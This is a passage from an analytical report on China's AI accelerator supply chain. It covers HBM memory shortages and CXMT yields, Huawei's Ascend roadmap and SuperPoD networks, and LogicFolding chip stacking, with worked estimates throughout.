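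A Chinese EUV machine that prints one good chip would still have to run around the clock, align layers more accurately than current DUV scanners, and work with masks and light-sensitive coatings made for EUV. SMIC would then have to design a process around it. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first EUV prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. Chinese engineers should be faster, because they know which approach works and some have built such machines before. But a first working chip in 2028 or 2030 would only begin the move to volume production, so SMIC will almost certainly have to rely on DUV for the capacity it adds this decade.

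## Why is memory the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips?

Huawei can get logic dies more easily than the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every logic die SMIC could supply, but only about 300,000 with the HBM it was likely to get. The 5 million figure depends on their high estimate of SMIC's capacity, but even a third of that figure would be more than five times what the memory supply allowed. Chinese trade negotiators apparently also saw memory as the main constraint, because in 2025 they asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM and did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

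### Prefill, decode and bandwidth

A language model answers a question in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. It can't start on a token until it has finished the one before, so the accelerator has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory again for each token.

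Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and stores each parameter in one byte. To produce a token, the accelerator reads 50 GB and performs about 100 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. On paper, an Ascend 950DT needs:

- for reading: 50 GB ÷ 4,000 GB per second = 12.5 milliseconds
- for arithmetic: 100 billion ÷ 1,000 trillion operations per second = 0.1 milliseconds

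It can therefore generate 80 tokens per second, while its arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. The 950PR has the same logic dies but only 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so it generates 32 tokens per second.

With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the accelerator can read the parameters once and apply them to every token. The arithmetic takes 200 milliseconds, while the reading still takes 12.5 milliseconds on the 950DT and 31 on the 950PR. Both chips therefore finish prefill at about the same time, so the 950DT's expensive memory brings almost no benefit at this stage.

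Operators make decode more efficient by answering many users together, since one reading of the parameters serves all of them. But each conversation also has its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip has to read for every token. If 100 conversations have caches of half a gigabyte each, the chip has to read another 50 GB at every step. The caches also take up space in memory. The Chinese developer MiniMax moves them to solid-state drives to get around the shortage of HBM, according to *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026). MiniMax reports 1,589 tokens per second per chip, level with rival models on Nvidia's GB300, though the result partly reflects differences between the models. Drives add space, but they are far too slow to replace HBM for data the chip needs at every step.

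### How manufacturers build HBM

HBM gets its bandwidth from its large number of connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation between HBM3 and HBM4, has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 gigabits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. That comes to up to 1.23 TB/s (1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8). An ordinary PC memory module has 64 data connections and would carry 77 GB/s at the same speed per connection.

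A manufacturer begins with wafers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and then:

1. etches thousands of deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper, which creates vertical connections called through-silicon vias;
2. glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds its back until only about 50 micrometers of silicon remain, roughly the thickness of a hair;
3. cuts the wafer into dies and tests them;
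4. stacks eight or twelve good dies on a base die that manages the traffic, joining the layers with tiny bumps of solder;
5. sends the stack to a packaging company, which mounts it on the interposer next to the logic die.

With dies of 24 gigabits, or 3 GB, an eight-high stack holds 24 GB and a twelve-high stack holds 36 GB.

The HBM stack must sit very close to the logic die because running thousands of wires across a circuit board would be impractical. So a company can't add HBM to a finished accelerator, and a shortage of stacks delays the whole package.

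### Why stacking multiplies losses

One bad layer can ruin a stack. If only 35% of the DRAM dies worked and a manufacturer stacked them untested, about one in 4,400 eight-high stacks would contain no bad die (0.35⁸ ≈ 0.0002). Testing the dies first avoids this, but thinning, heating and bonding can still crack or warp a good die. If each layer is added successfully 95.6% of the time, 70% of eight-high stacks survive but only 58% of twelve-high ones. A failed twelve-high stack also wastes 50% more dies than a failed eight-high one.

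Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35% of the dies for CXMT's eight-high HBM3 work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. By their numbers, CXMT loses far more in making the dies than in stacking them, although they call stacking the main obstacle. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to meet stricter requirements.

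Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports similar numbers for CXMT's newer HBM3E. Two people familiar with the product put its yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. The article doesn't make clear whether this is the yield for individual dies or finished stacks. If it covers only dies, and 70% of stacks survive assembly, CXMT's overall yield would be 14% to 21%.

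### CXMT's progress by late 2026

CXMT was founded in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei and built its first products on patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. It is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM manufacturer, with 10% of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron take practically all the revenue in HBM.

CXMT's HBM3 has taken longer than expected. The company delivered samples to Huawei before the end of 2025, and Han and Li expected a launch in 2026 (*CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*). Mujtaba then reported a delay to the second half of 2026 (*China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). In June 2026, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-high HBM3 consistently. They thought it increasingly likely that the company would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E.

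CXMT made HBM3E sooner than some reports had suggested. Zuhair's *China's CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* gave 2027 as the target, but The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in late August 2026 that CXMT was already making it in small quantities. Patel and colleagues had correctly predicted HBM3E for 2026. By late October, CXMT had sent two versions to chip designers, one of them revised to improve yield, and expected to begin limited production within two months. One Reuters source said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT is therefore further behind the leaders than the name suggests, and Samsung was already selling HBM4.

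Small quantities of HBM3E don't relieve the shortage. Downing (2026) noted on November 25, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume yet.

Other Chinese suppliers are further behind. XMC's output isn't public, but Epoch AI assumes it is a tenth of CXMT's. YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, plans to use half of a new plant for DRAM and is expected to concentrate on assembling HBM with local partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. YMTC already bonds wafers together in its flash products, which should help with the HBM work. Epoch AI thinks two other memory companies, JHICC and Swaysure, could also become significant HBM producers by 2030.

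### From wafers to accelerators

CXMT has plenty of DRAM capacity but uses little of it for HBM. The table shows estimates by Wang and colleagues for the end of each year.

| End of year | CXMT's total wafer starts per month | For HBM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The figures for 2027 and 2028 assume that the government will press CXMT to make more HBM. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) was more optimistic about 2026, forecasting that CXMT would move about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3 and start mass production by the end of the year. The news from the autumn fits the lower estimate better.

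To see how few accelerators these wafers support, assume that a wafer holds 500 HBM dies of about 120 mm² each. CXMT hasn't published a die size, but this is typical of HBM. With the yields from the model above, and an 80% packaging yield, one wafer gives:

- 500 × 35% = 175 working dies
- 175 ÷ 8 × 70% ≈ 15 working stacks
- 15 ÷ 4 × 80% ≈ 3 accelerators with four stacks each

In the earlier example, a logic wafer from SMIC supplies about 20 finished Ascend 950s, so each logic wafer needs six or seven wafers of HBM. At SK Hynix's yield of 70%, one memory wafer would be enough for almost nine accelerators instead of about three. Better yield could therefore nearly triple the supply of HBM without any more wafers.

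Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, which would use 960,000 stacks at four per accelerator. CXMT should reach 30,000 HBM wafer starts a month only at the end of the year, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of an accelerator, so accelerators finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If HBM production grew steadily from almost nothing at the start of 2025, CXMT started about 106,000 wafers in that period, enough for 1.6 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which would give it about 1.4 million stacks. After packaging losses, that is enough for 275,000 accelerators, fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000.

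The calculation is also a rough check on Patel and colleagues' forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. They were right that volume would stay small, but 2 million may have been too high.

The estimate of 240,000 may also be too high, because it dates from before the 950DT went on sale. Brokers cited in CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) expected volume supply only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, limited mainly by capacity rather than demand. If so, some of the accelerators counted for 2026 would reach customers in 2027.

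### Huawei's two kinds of memory

Huawei responded to the shortage by reserving its scarcest memory for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 that needs it most. "DT" stands for decode and training, while the 950PR is for prefill. The last column of the table gives the ratio of each chip's 8-bit arithmetic rate to its memory bandwidth. A high ratio suits prefill, in which the chip performs many operations on each byte it reads.

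| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 625 |
| Ascend 950DT | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 250 |
| Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 208 |

Huawei calls the memory in the 950PR HiBL 1.0 and the memory in the 950DT HiZQ 2.0, and describes both as its own HBM. TrendForce points out that Huawei has not disclosed where or how either is made.

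Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR. Its memory has the same capacity as the older 910C's but only half the bandwidth. In an image said to show the chip, the memory sits above and below the two logic dies, too far away for HBM, with what look like input and output dies at the sides. The 950PR was also in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but hardly any HBM. CXMT could also have designed a custom memory for Huawei that follows no industry standard. The evidence is circumstantial, and a teardown would show which memory the chip uses.

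The 144 GB version of Huawei's 950DT implies four twelve-high HBM stacks of 36 GB each. The 96 GB version has the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth, so it probably has four eight-high stacks. A 144 GB chip with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and 3 TB/s. Eight-high stacks are easier for CXMT to make and use a third fewer DRAM dies. Foreign HBM obtained outside legal channels would also fit the specifications, so they can't identify the supplier.

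The split has worked better than some analysts expected, including Patel and colleagues, who had dismissed LPDDR and similar memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, half of its estimated output, and none of them need standard HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has nearly the same profile, with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth and the same 4-bit arithmetic rate.

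However, a data center can't replace its decode chips with a larger number of prefill chips without slowing down each response. In the example above, a user would wait two and a half times as long for each token from a 950PR. Dividing the work also requires sending the KV cache from one group of chips to the other. The cheaper memory is most useful for long prompts with short answers, such as summarizing documents, and least useful for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply.

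Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, will need much more memory. Huawei has moved the chip forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists its memory as 288 GB. That is three times as much as the smaller 950DT has, but the 960DT has only twice the computing power. A fixed supply of HBM would therefore provide a third less computing power in 960DTs than in 950DTs. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, reported in November that Huawei had already told some clients to find their own HBM, so a chip can be ready on schedule and still lack memory.

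Huawei is also designing HBM with more data connections. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's researchers will present a stack with 4,096 connections, twice as many as HBM4, at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. With more connections, each one can run more slowly and the stack can still deliver the same bandwidth. To supply 1 TB/s, as each stack in a 950DT does, a standard stack with 1,024 connections must run each at about 8 gigabits per second, while a stack with 4,096 would need only about 2. This design could suit a manufacturer whose HBM3E is slower than its competitors'.

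The design bonds five whole wafers together, so manufacturers cannot select good dies before stacking them. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked and the design had no spare circuits to repair faults, only 33% of the stacks would be free of bad dies (0.80⁵). With 35% working dies, about 0.5% of the stacks would be free of bad ones. A wider interface would improve Huawei's bandwidth, but it would not ease the shortage of good dies because each gigabyte would still need the same amount of DRAM.

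### Competing buyers and a worldwide shortage

Huawei has to share CXMT's output with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. That may be too high, since the designers publicly named as testing CXMT's HBM3E are Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. Alibaba also owns nearly 4% of CXMT and is a major customer for its ordinary memory. DeepSeek alone plans to buy at least 160,000 950DTs, which is two-thirds of the number that Chinese HBM might support in 2026.

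CXMT earns more from ordinary DRAM. AI data centers have caused a worldwide memory shortage, and CXMT's average selling price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters up to March 2026, according to Wang and colleagues. Together, these increases more than quadrupled the price. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70%, even though its DDR5 memory for computers costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals'.

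A wafer of ordinary DRAM also gives more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT would have to charge over three times as much per gigabyte for HBM to earn the same revenue per wafer, and it would also have to pay for the stacking. It therefore makes commercial sense for CXMT to keep HBM production small until its HBM yield improves. The prospectus for its 2026 share sale doesn't mention HBM, though the company may have left it out partly to avoid drawing American attention.

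Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, argues that higher profits from the shortage give CXMT more resources to expand into HBM in the longer term. But while ordinary memory remains so profitable, any expansion will probably depend on state pressure. The shortage also affects Huawei's 950PR if the chip's memory resembles LPDDR, because Huawei would then be competing with phone makers for the same wafers, at prices that have also risen.

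### Which steps still need foreign tools?

CXMT makes its DRAM wafers with many of the same imported machines as a logic foundry, including ASML's immersion scanners, but it doesn't yet need EUV. In September 2026, it announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM process. Wang and colleagues consider this generation feasible without EUV because Micron made a comparable one that way, but they expect it to be harder to manufacture, especially for HBM dies.

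The steps specific to HBM require other machines. The table is based mainly on Epoch AI's survey of equipment for bonding chips in layers, a process that shares most of its steps with HBM production.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam only |
| Filling the vias with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
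| Attaching wafers to carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited |
| Cutting out dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No |
| Joining the layers | Hanmi | On advanced models |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

CXMT depends on foreign suppliers at almost every step, but it can still legally buy much of what it needs. According to Patel and colleagues, older bonding machines can do the work more slowly at little extra cost, which weakens the restriction on Hanmi's machines. The Chinese packaging companies Tongfu and JCET are also building capacity for vias and stacking, so restrictions on CXMT alone would miss part of the supply chain.

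Chinese toolmakers are developing replacements. Naura introduced a machine in March 2026 that bonds copper directly to copper, and Hwatsing makes equipment for polishing the surfaces. Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision are working on tools for HBM assembly, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* could not establish exactly what U-Precision offers or whether it sells such tools.

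Making the vias is the step most exposed to export controls. In September 2025, CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, though it had stockpiled years' worth of other tools. It could still buy leading via-making machines from Japan, so how quickly it can move more of its 350,000 wafers a month to HBM depends partly on whether Japan keeps allowing those sales.

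## Can larger systems and stacked chips make up for weaker transistors?

More memory would let Huawei finish more accelerators, but each one would still do far less work than one of Nvidia's. Huawei is trying to compensate by connecting more chips into a single machine and, in the longer term, by stacking transistors in layers. The larger machines already help with some kinds of work, but they need more power, floor space and memory. A phone processor already uses stacking, but Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an AI chip until about 2030.

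### The gap per chip

The Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second (2 PFLOPS) in 4-bit arithmetic (FP4). Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.75 times as much. In 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), the 950 runs at about half the speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022.

Die size explains part of the difference. The B300 has two logic dies of 850 mm² each and the 950 has two of about 400 mm² each, so Nvidia uses roughly 2.1 times as much silicon. The B300 still does about 3.2 times as much 4-bit work per square millimeter as the 950. Epoch AI attributes the overall gap to die area, transistor density, clock speed, power limits and the design of the matrix-multiplication circuits.

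In September 2026 Huawei moved up part of its roadmap. The table combines the keynote text in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) with the 2025 schedule listed by Converge Digest and others. The 4 PFLOPS figure for the 960DT comes from 李 (2026), *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. The later figures are projections based on Huawei's promise to double performance with each generation.

| Chip | FP4 arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | 2025 schedule | September 2026 schedule |
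|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | 4 PFLOPS | 9.6 TB/s | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | about 4 PFLOPS | – | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | about 8 PFLOPS | 14.4 TB/s | Q4 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | about 16 PFLOPS | – | – | 2029 |

Before this revision, Epoch AI expected the per-chip gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 PFLOPS, would compete with the 950. If the 960DT reaches customers early in the year, the gap will be about 9 times (35 ÷ 4 = 8.75). Huawei has said only that the chip will be ready by then, and the memory shortage could delay volume sales.

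The estimated lag of three to four years hardly changes. The 960DT will match the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic a little over four years after the H100 began shipping, compared with about five under the old schedule. Epoch AI's four-year figure depends on the 970, which Huawei still plans for 2028 and which is likely to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth. ServerNews gives 9.6 TB/s for the 960DT, which is more than the 8 TB/s of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, only about two years older, but less than the 22 TB/s of Nvidia's Rubin.

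Little of the planned improvement can come from better transistors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 and 960 on N+3 and the 970 on N+4, which should be about 20% denser than N+3. To quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, Huawei needs a factor of about 3.3 (4 ÷ 1.2) from other sources. If that whole factor came from extra silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, more than three dies of the maximum size.

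That would make each package more powerful without increasing China's total computing power. If Huawei doubles a chip's performance by doubling its silicon, each wafer supplies half as many chips. Better circuits or higher clock speeds would raise the total, but the roadmap doesn't show how much Huawei expects from them. Nvidia is also putting more silicon in each package. TSMC plans packages with 5.5 times the area of a maximum-size die in 2026 and 14 times in 2028.

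### Tau scaling and the SuperPoD

Huawei calls its overall approach "tau scaling", after the Greek letter engineers use for a time constant. Chipmakers have traditionally improved chips by shrinking transistors. Tau scaling instead aims to reduce the time signals take to cross devices, circuits, chips and whole systems, as KrASIA's *Huawei Mate XT 2 debuts Kirin 9050 Pro* explains. Ahmad and Wagner note that other companies pursue the same idea under the name system-technology co-optimization.

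Huawei applies this approach to whole systems with the SuperPoD, a group of accelerators connected by one fast network so that software can treat them as a single computer. When Huawei announced its largest SuperPoDs in September 2025, its rotating chairman Eric Xu presented them as a way to meet demand with the process nodes "practically available to the Chinese mainland".

The table compares them with Nvidia's racks. The bandwidth figures are for one direction, so they are half the two-way figures that both companies advertise.

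| System | Accelerators | Bandwidth per chip | Can all chips communicate at full speed at once? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes | In use |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | up to 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No | In use with 1,024 chips |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD, 2025 plan | up to 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | No | Originally due in Q4 2027 |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | up to 4,096 | – | – | Due in 2027 |
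| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes | In use |
| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Yes | Due in the second half of 2026 |

Chip count is a poor measure of these machines' performance. An Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips performs 2 EFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, about twice as much as a rack of 72 B300s. A rack of 72 Rubins would perform 2.5 EFLOPS. The full Atlas 950 would match the performance of six or seven Rubin racks. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* lists its size as 128 racks on 1,000 square meters of floor.

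### Why the shape of the network matters

The network inside an NVL72 rack is non-blocking, meaning all 72 accelerators can send data to any of the others at full speed at the same time. Bandwidth falls from 900 to 100 GB/s per chip once data leaves the rack, so developers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside it. Huawei built a non-blocking network for all 384 chips of CloudMatrix, using copper cables within each rack and optical links between racks.

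It could not do the same for 8,192 chips, so the Atlas 950 connects them in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups joined by another layer of switches. Neighboring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several links shared with other chips. A chip can send data into the network at the 1 TB/s shown in the table, but the data may arrive more slowly, depending on its destination and the other traffic.

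Huawei doesn't publish the capacity of the upper levels, so an example has to rely on an assumption. Suppose the links leaving a group of 1,024 chips can carry a quarter of what those chips can send. If every chip sends data evenly to all the others, about seven-eighths of it has to leave the group, which limits each chip to:

1 TB/s × 0.25 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.29 TB/s

That is less than a chip gets in the older CloudMatrix. But if the software can keep 80% of the traffic inside the group, the remaining 20% fits through the links and each chip can send at the full rate.

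Mixture-of-experts models suit this kind of network fairly well. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. An operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips so that each chip stores and runs fewer of them, which helps when the chips are weak. The chips must exchange many messages, but most are tiny. According to Huawei, 96% are two bytes long. Latency therefore matters more than bandwidth. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) gives a round-trip time of 3 microseconds for the Atlas 950. A 1 TB/s link could carry 3 megabytes in that time, so its bandwidth is irrelevant for a two-byte message.

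Performance suffers most when distant chips must exchange large amounts of data at the same time, as can happen in parts of training. Good software can arrange some of this work so that chips mainly exchange data with their neighbors. Google's network of 9,216 accelerators also favors nearby chips, so the approach is sound. But Google has had years to tune the software it writes for its own chips, and Huawei's software is less mature.

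Huawei's published figures for the benefit are hard to reconcile. One of its executives, Yang Chaobin, said that the network raises utilization in a cluster of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%, 李 reported. Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic that goes into the model, so the gain is 1.75 times. The keynote text in 财经网 gives a gain of 2.75 times for a cluster of 4,096-chip SuperPoDs over one built from eight-chip servers, based on a simulation by a Huawei laboratory. According to the same text, communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. Eliminating 40% of the time would speed up training by only 1.67 times (1 ÷ 0.6). For a gain of 2.75 times, communication would have to take up 64% of the time and be eliminated entirely. The lower figure is more believable, but even that would require eliminating almost all the communication time.

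### Announced, shown and delivered

The machines Huawei has shown are much smaller than those it announced. It planned the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 for the last quarter of 2026. The first working one, exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026, had 1,024 chips in 16 racks. That is one of the eight groups in the full design, so the exhibit could not test the layer of switches between groups, where congestion is most likely.

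Huawei said in September that Atlas 950 systems were in commercial use. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, puts the maximum for that generation at 1,024 chips. This suggests that customers are getting the smaller machine.

The next-generation system has also shrunk, at least for now. Huawei's English announcement, carried by newswit as *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), describes an Atlas 960E with up to 4,096 chips, about a quarter of the 15,488 planned a year earlier. It isn't clear whether the 960E will replace the larger design or be sold alongside it.

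The whole system will arrive later than the chip. 王 (2026) reported in *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相* that Huawei would launch an air-cooled version in the second quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the third. 董's article on the financial site Wallstreetcn, *华为全联接大会*, puts both versions a quarter later. The 960E is liquid-cooled, so it will come out at most one quarter earlier than the system in the 2025 plan.

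Reports also differ on what Huawei has sold. At the September conference, it announced that customers had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs. 董 took these to be Atlas 950 systems, while TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) and the keynote text describe them as systems from the older 910C generation. The older generation is much more likely. Huawei had already counted over 750 of the older 384-chip systems in July. A thousand of them would contain 384,000 chips if all were full size, which fits Epoch AI's production estimates. A thousand Atlas 950s with 1,024 chips each would contain about a million, nearly all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

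Chip production also limits Huawei's larger plans. Huawei announced a SuperCluster for the end of 2026 with 524 EFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic, which would need about 524,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only 320,000 of the 950DT, the version for training, in 2026, even with smuggled memory.

Memory will be just as scarce for the 960E. With 288 GB per chip, one full system needs 1.18 million GB of HBM. In 2026, Chinese HBM should be enough for 240,000 of the smaller 950DTs at 96 GB each, or about 23 million GB in total. A larger system can use scarce chips more effectively, but it doesn't increase the supply, and the same memory would fill only about 20 Atlas 960Es.

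### Power and failures

Matching a system of strong chips with a larger number of weak ones takes more electricity. If each card in a full Atlas 950 drew 600 W, as the 950PR does, the accelerators alone would use 4.9 MW. About 17 racks of B300s would match its 4-bit arithmetic speed, and their accelerators would draw 1.7 MW at the maximum rating of 1,400 W each. Both totals leave out cooling and the network, which probably adds more to Huawei's total because its system has more switches and optical parts.

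Those optical parts also fail. Ordinary optical modules plug into the edge of a server, so signals from the accelerator have to travel some distance over copper to reach them. Huawei's 960E uses near-packaged optics (NPO), which converts the signals to light within a few centimeters of the chip. Huawei says that 5,500 of its new optical units replace 48,000 ordinary modules. The numbers are consistent, since 5,500 units at 7.2 terabits per second carry about as much as 48,000 modules at 0.8.

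Huawei puts the power saved on optics at over 550 kW, or about 134 W per accelerator. It also expects the system to run twice as long between faults and to be available 99.8% of the time, which would mean about 17.5 hours out of service a year. These are Huawei's figures for a product it has yet to ship, and availability is a poor guide to how often a single failed chip interrupts a training run. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip Blackwell racks, and Epoch AI expects a system a hundred times larger to be harder to make.

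### How LogicFolding works

LogicFolding applies tau scaling inside the chip. Other companies already stack memory on logic, or place a computing die on top of one that handles connections. Huawei wants to divide a single block of logic between two layers so that they work as one circuit. In outline, the process is:

1. Designers choose which parts of a circuit go on which layer, concentrating on the longest signal paths because the slowest path sets the clock speed. Ordinary design software assumes a flat chip. Researchers at Peking University have built a prototype tool for folded ones.
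2. The foundry makes the two layers on separate wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring, and finishes each surface with tiny copper pads.
3. Machines polish the surfaces until they are extremely flat, align the wafers face to face and press them together. The insulating surfaces bond, and heat joins each copper pad to the one opposite. This is hybrid bonding.
4. The manufacturer thins one wafer and connects the chip to the outside through vertical holes filled with copper, the same kind of via that HBM uses.

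Solder bumps, which join the layers in most HBM, are too large and too far apart for this purpose. gentic.news, citing an analysis by SemiAnalysis, reports that the pads in Huawei's 2026 phone chips are spaced 1.5 micrometers apart, compared with 6 for TSMC's stacking technology and 9 for Intel's. If that is right, Huawei fits 16 times as many connections as TSMC into the same area. Even so, on N+3 there would be only one pad for about every 255 transistors in each layer. Designers can put different groups of transistors on different layers, but they can't freely route every wire between layers.

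The main benefit of stacking logic is shorter wires. Splitting a square block of logic across two layers, each with half the area, shortens its sides and the wires that run across it by 29% (1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71). The delay in a plain wire rises with the square of its length, so it falls by about half. Designers normally limit this delay by placing small amplifiers, called buffers, along long wires. Shorter wires need fewer buffers, which saves space and power. Designers can use the time saved to run the chip faster, or keep the same speed and lower the voltage.

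Stacking makes a chip harder to cool, because two layers of transistors sit on the area of one and heat from the layer farther from the cooler has to pass through the other. Lowering the voltage reduces the heat, so a designer may have to use part of the gain from folding to run the chip at a lower voltage.

### What the first folded phone chip shows

Huawei first used LogicFolding in the Kirin 9050 Pro, which powers the Mate XT 2 and the newer Mate 90 Pro Max. The Geekerwan teardown shows that Huawei used it fairly cautiously. In the fastest core, most of the computing circuits are in the upper die. The caches, which hold data the core is about to need, are in the lower die, directly beneath the circuits that read them. The graphics and AI processors also span both dies, Bùi reports. About 80,000 vias pass through the lower die, and the empty space they need around them takes up 8% of its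 usable area.

Huawei claims that the new chip has 54% higher density than the Kirin 9030 Pro, 41% lower power in the fast CPU cores and a 13% higher peak clock speed. A core cannot deliver the power saving and the higher clock speed at once, because they apply at different settings. The power saving compares the new core at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 V with the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 V, which Huawei says perform equally. The higher clock speed requires the full 1.1 V.

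Since switching power rises with clock speed and with the square of the voltage, the new settings would save almost as much on any chip:

(0.9 ÷ 1.1)² × (2.5 ÷ 2.75) ≈ 0.61

That is a reduction of 39%. The achievement is that the folded core can do the same work at these lower settings.

Geekerwan's tests support the claim of better efficiency. At the same clock speed, the new chip's CPU used over 30% less power than its predecessor's, according to 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026), although the manufacturing process had not moved on a generation and the core design had changed little. Stacking is the obvious explanation, but a more mature N+3 process could account for some of the saving. The same tests gave these scores in Geekbench 7, a general benchmark:

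| Processor | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro (2023) | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Apple A19 Pro | 3,421 | 10,099 |

The new chip is 14% faster than the old one on a single core and 20% faster on all cores. It narrowly beats Apple's 2023 A17 Pro on all cores but is a third slower on a single core. The benchmark isn't yet adapted to Huawei's operating system, and 快科技 thinks the chip's true performance is 10% to 15% higher. That would still leave it well behind the A17 Pro on a single core.

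The investment research firm Bernstein concluded that Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips had shrunk from about four years to three, according to 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026). Bernstein based its comparison with the A17 Pro on multi-core performance, where Huawei does best. It considers yield and heat unsolved problems for mass production.

### Reading Huawei's density figures

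Huawei reports 155 million transistors per square millimeter for the Kirin 9030 Pro, more than a third above the roughly 114 million that Ahmad and Wagner obtain by the standard metric. If the same ratio applies to the Kirin 9050 Pro, its advertised 238 million corresponds to about 174 million by the standard metric.

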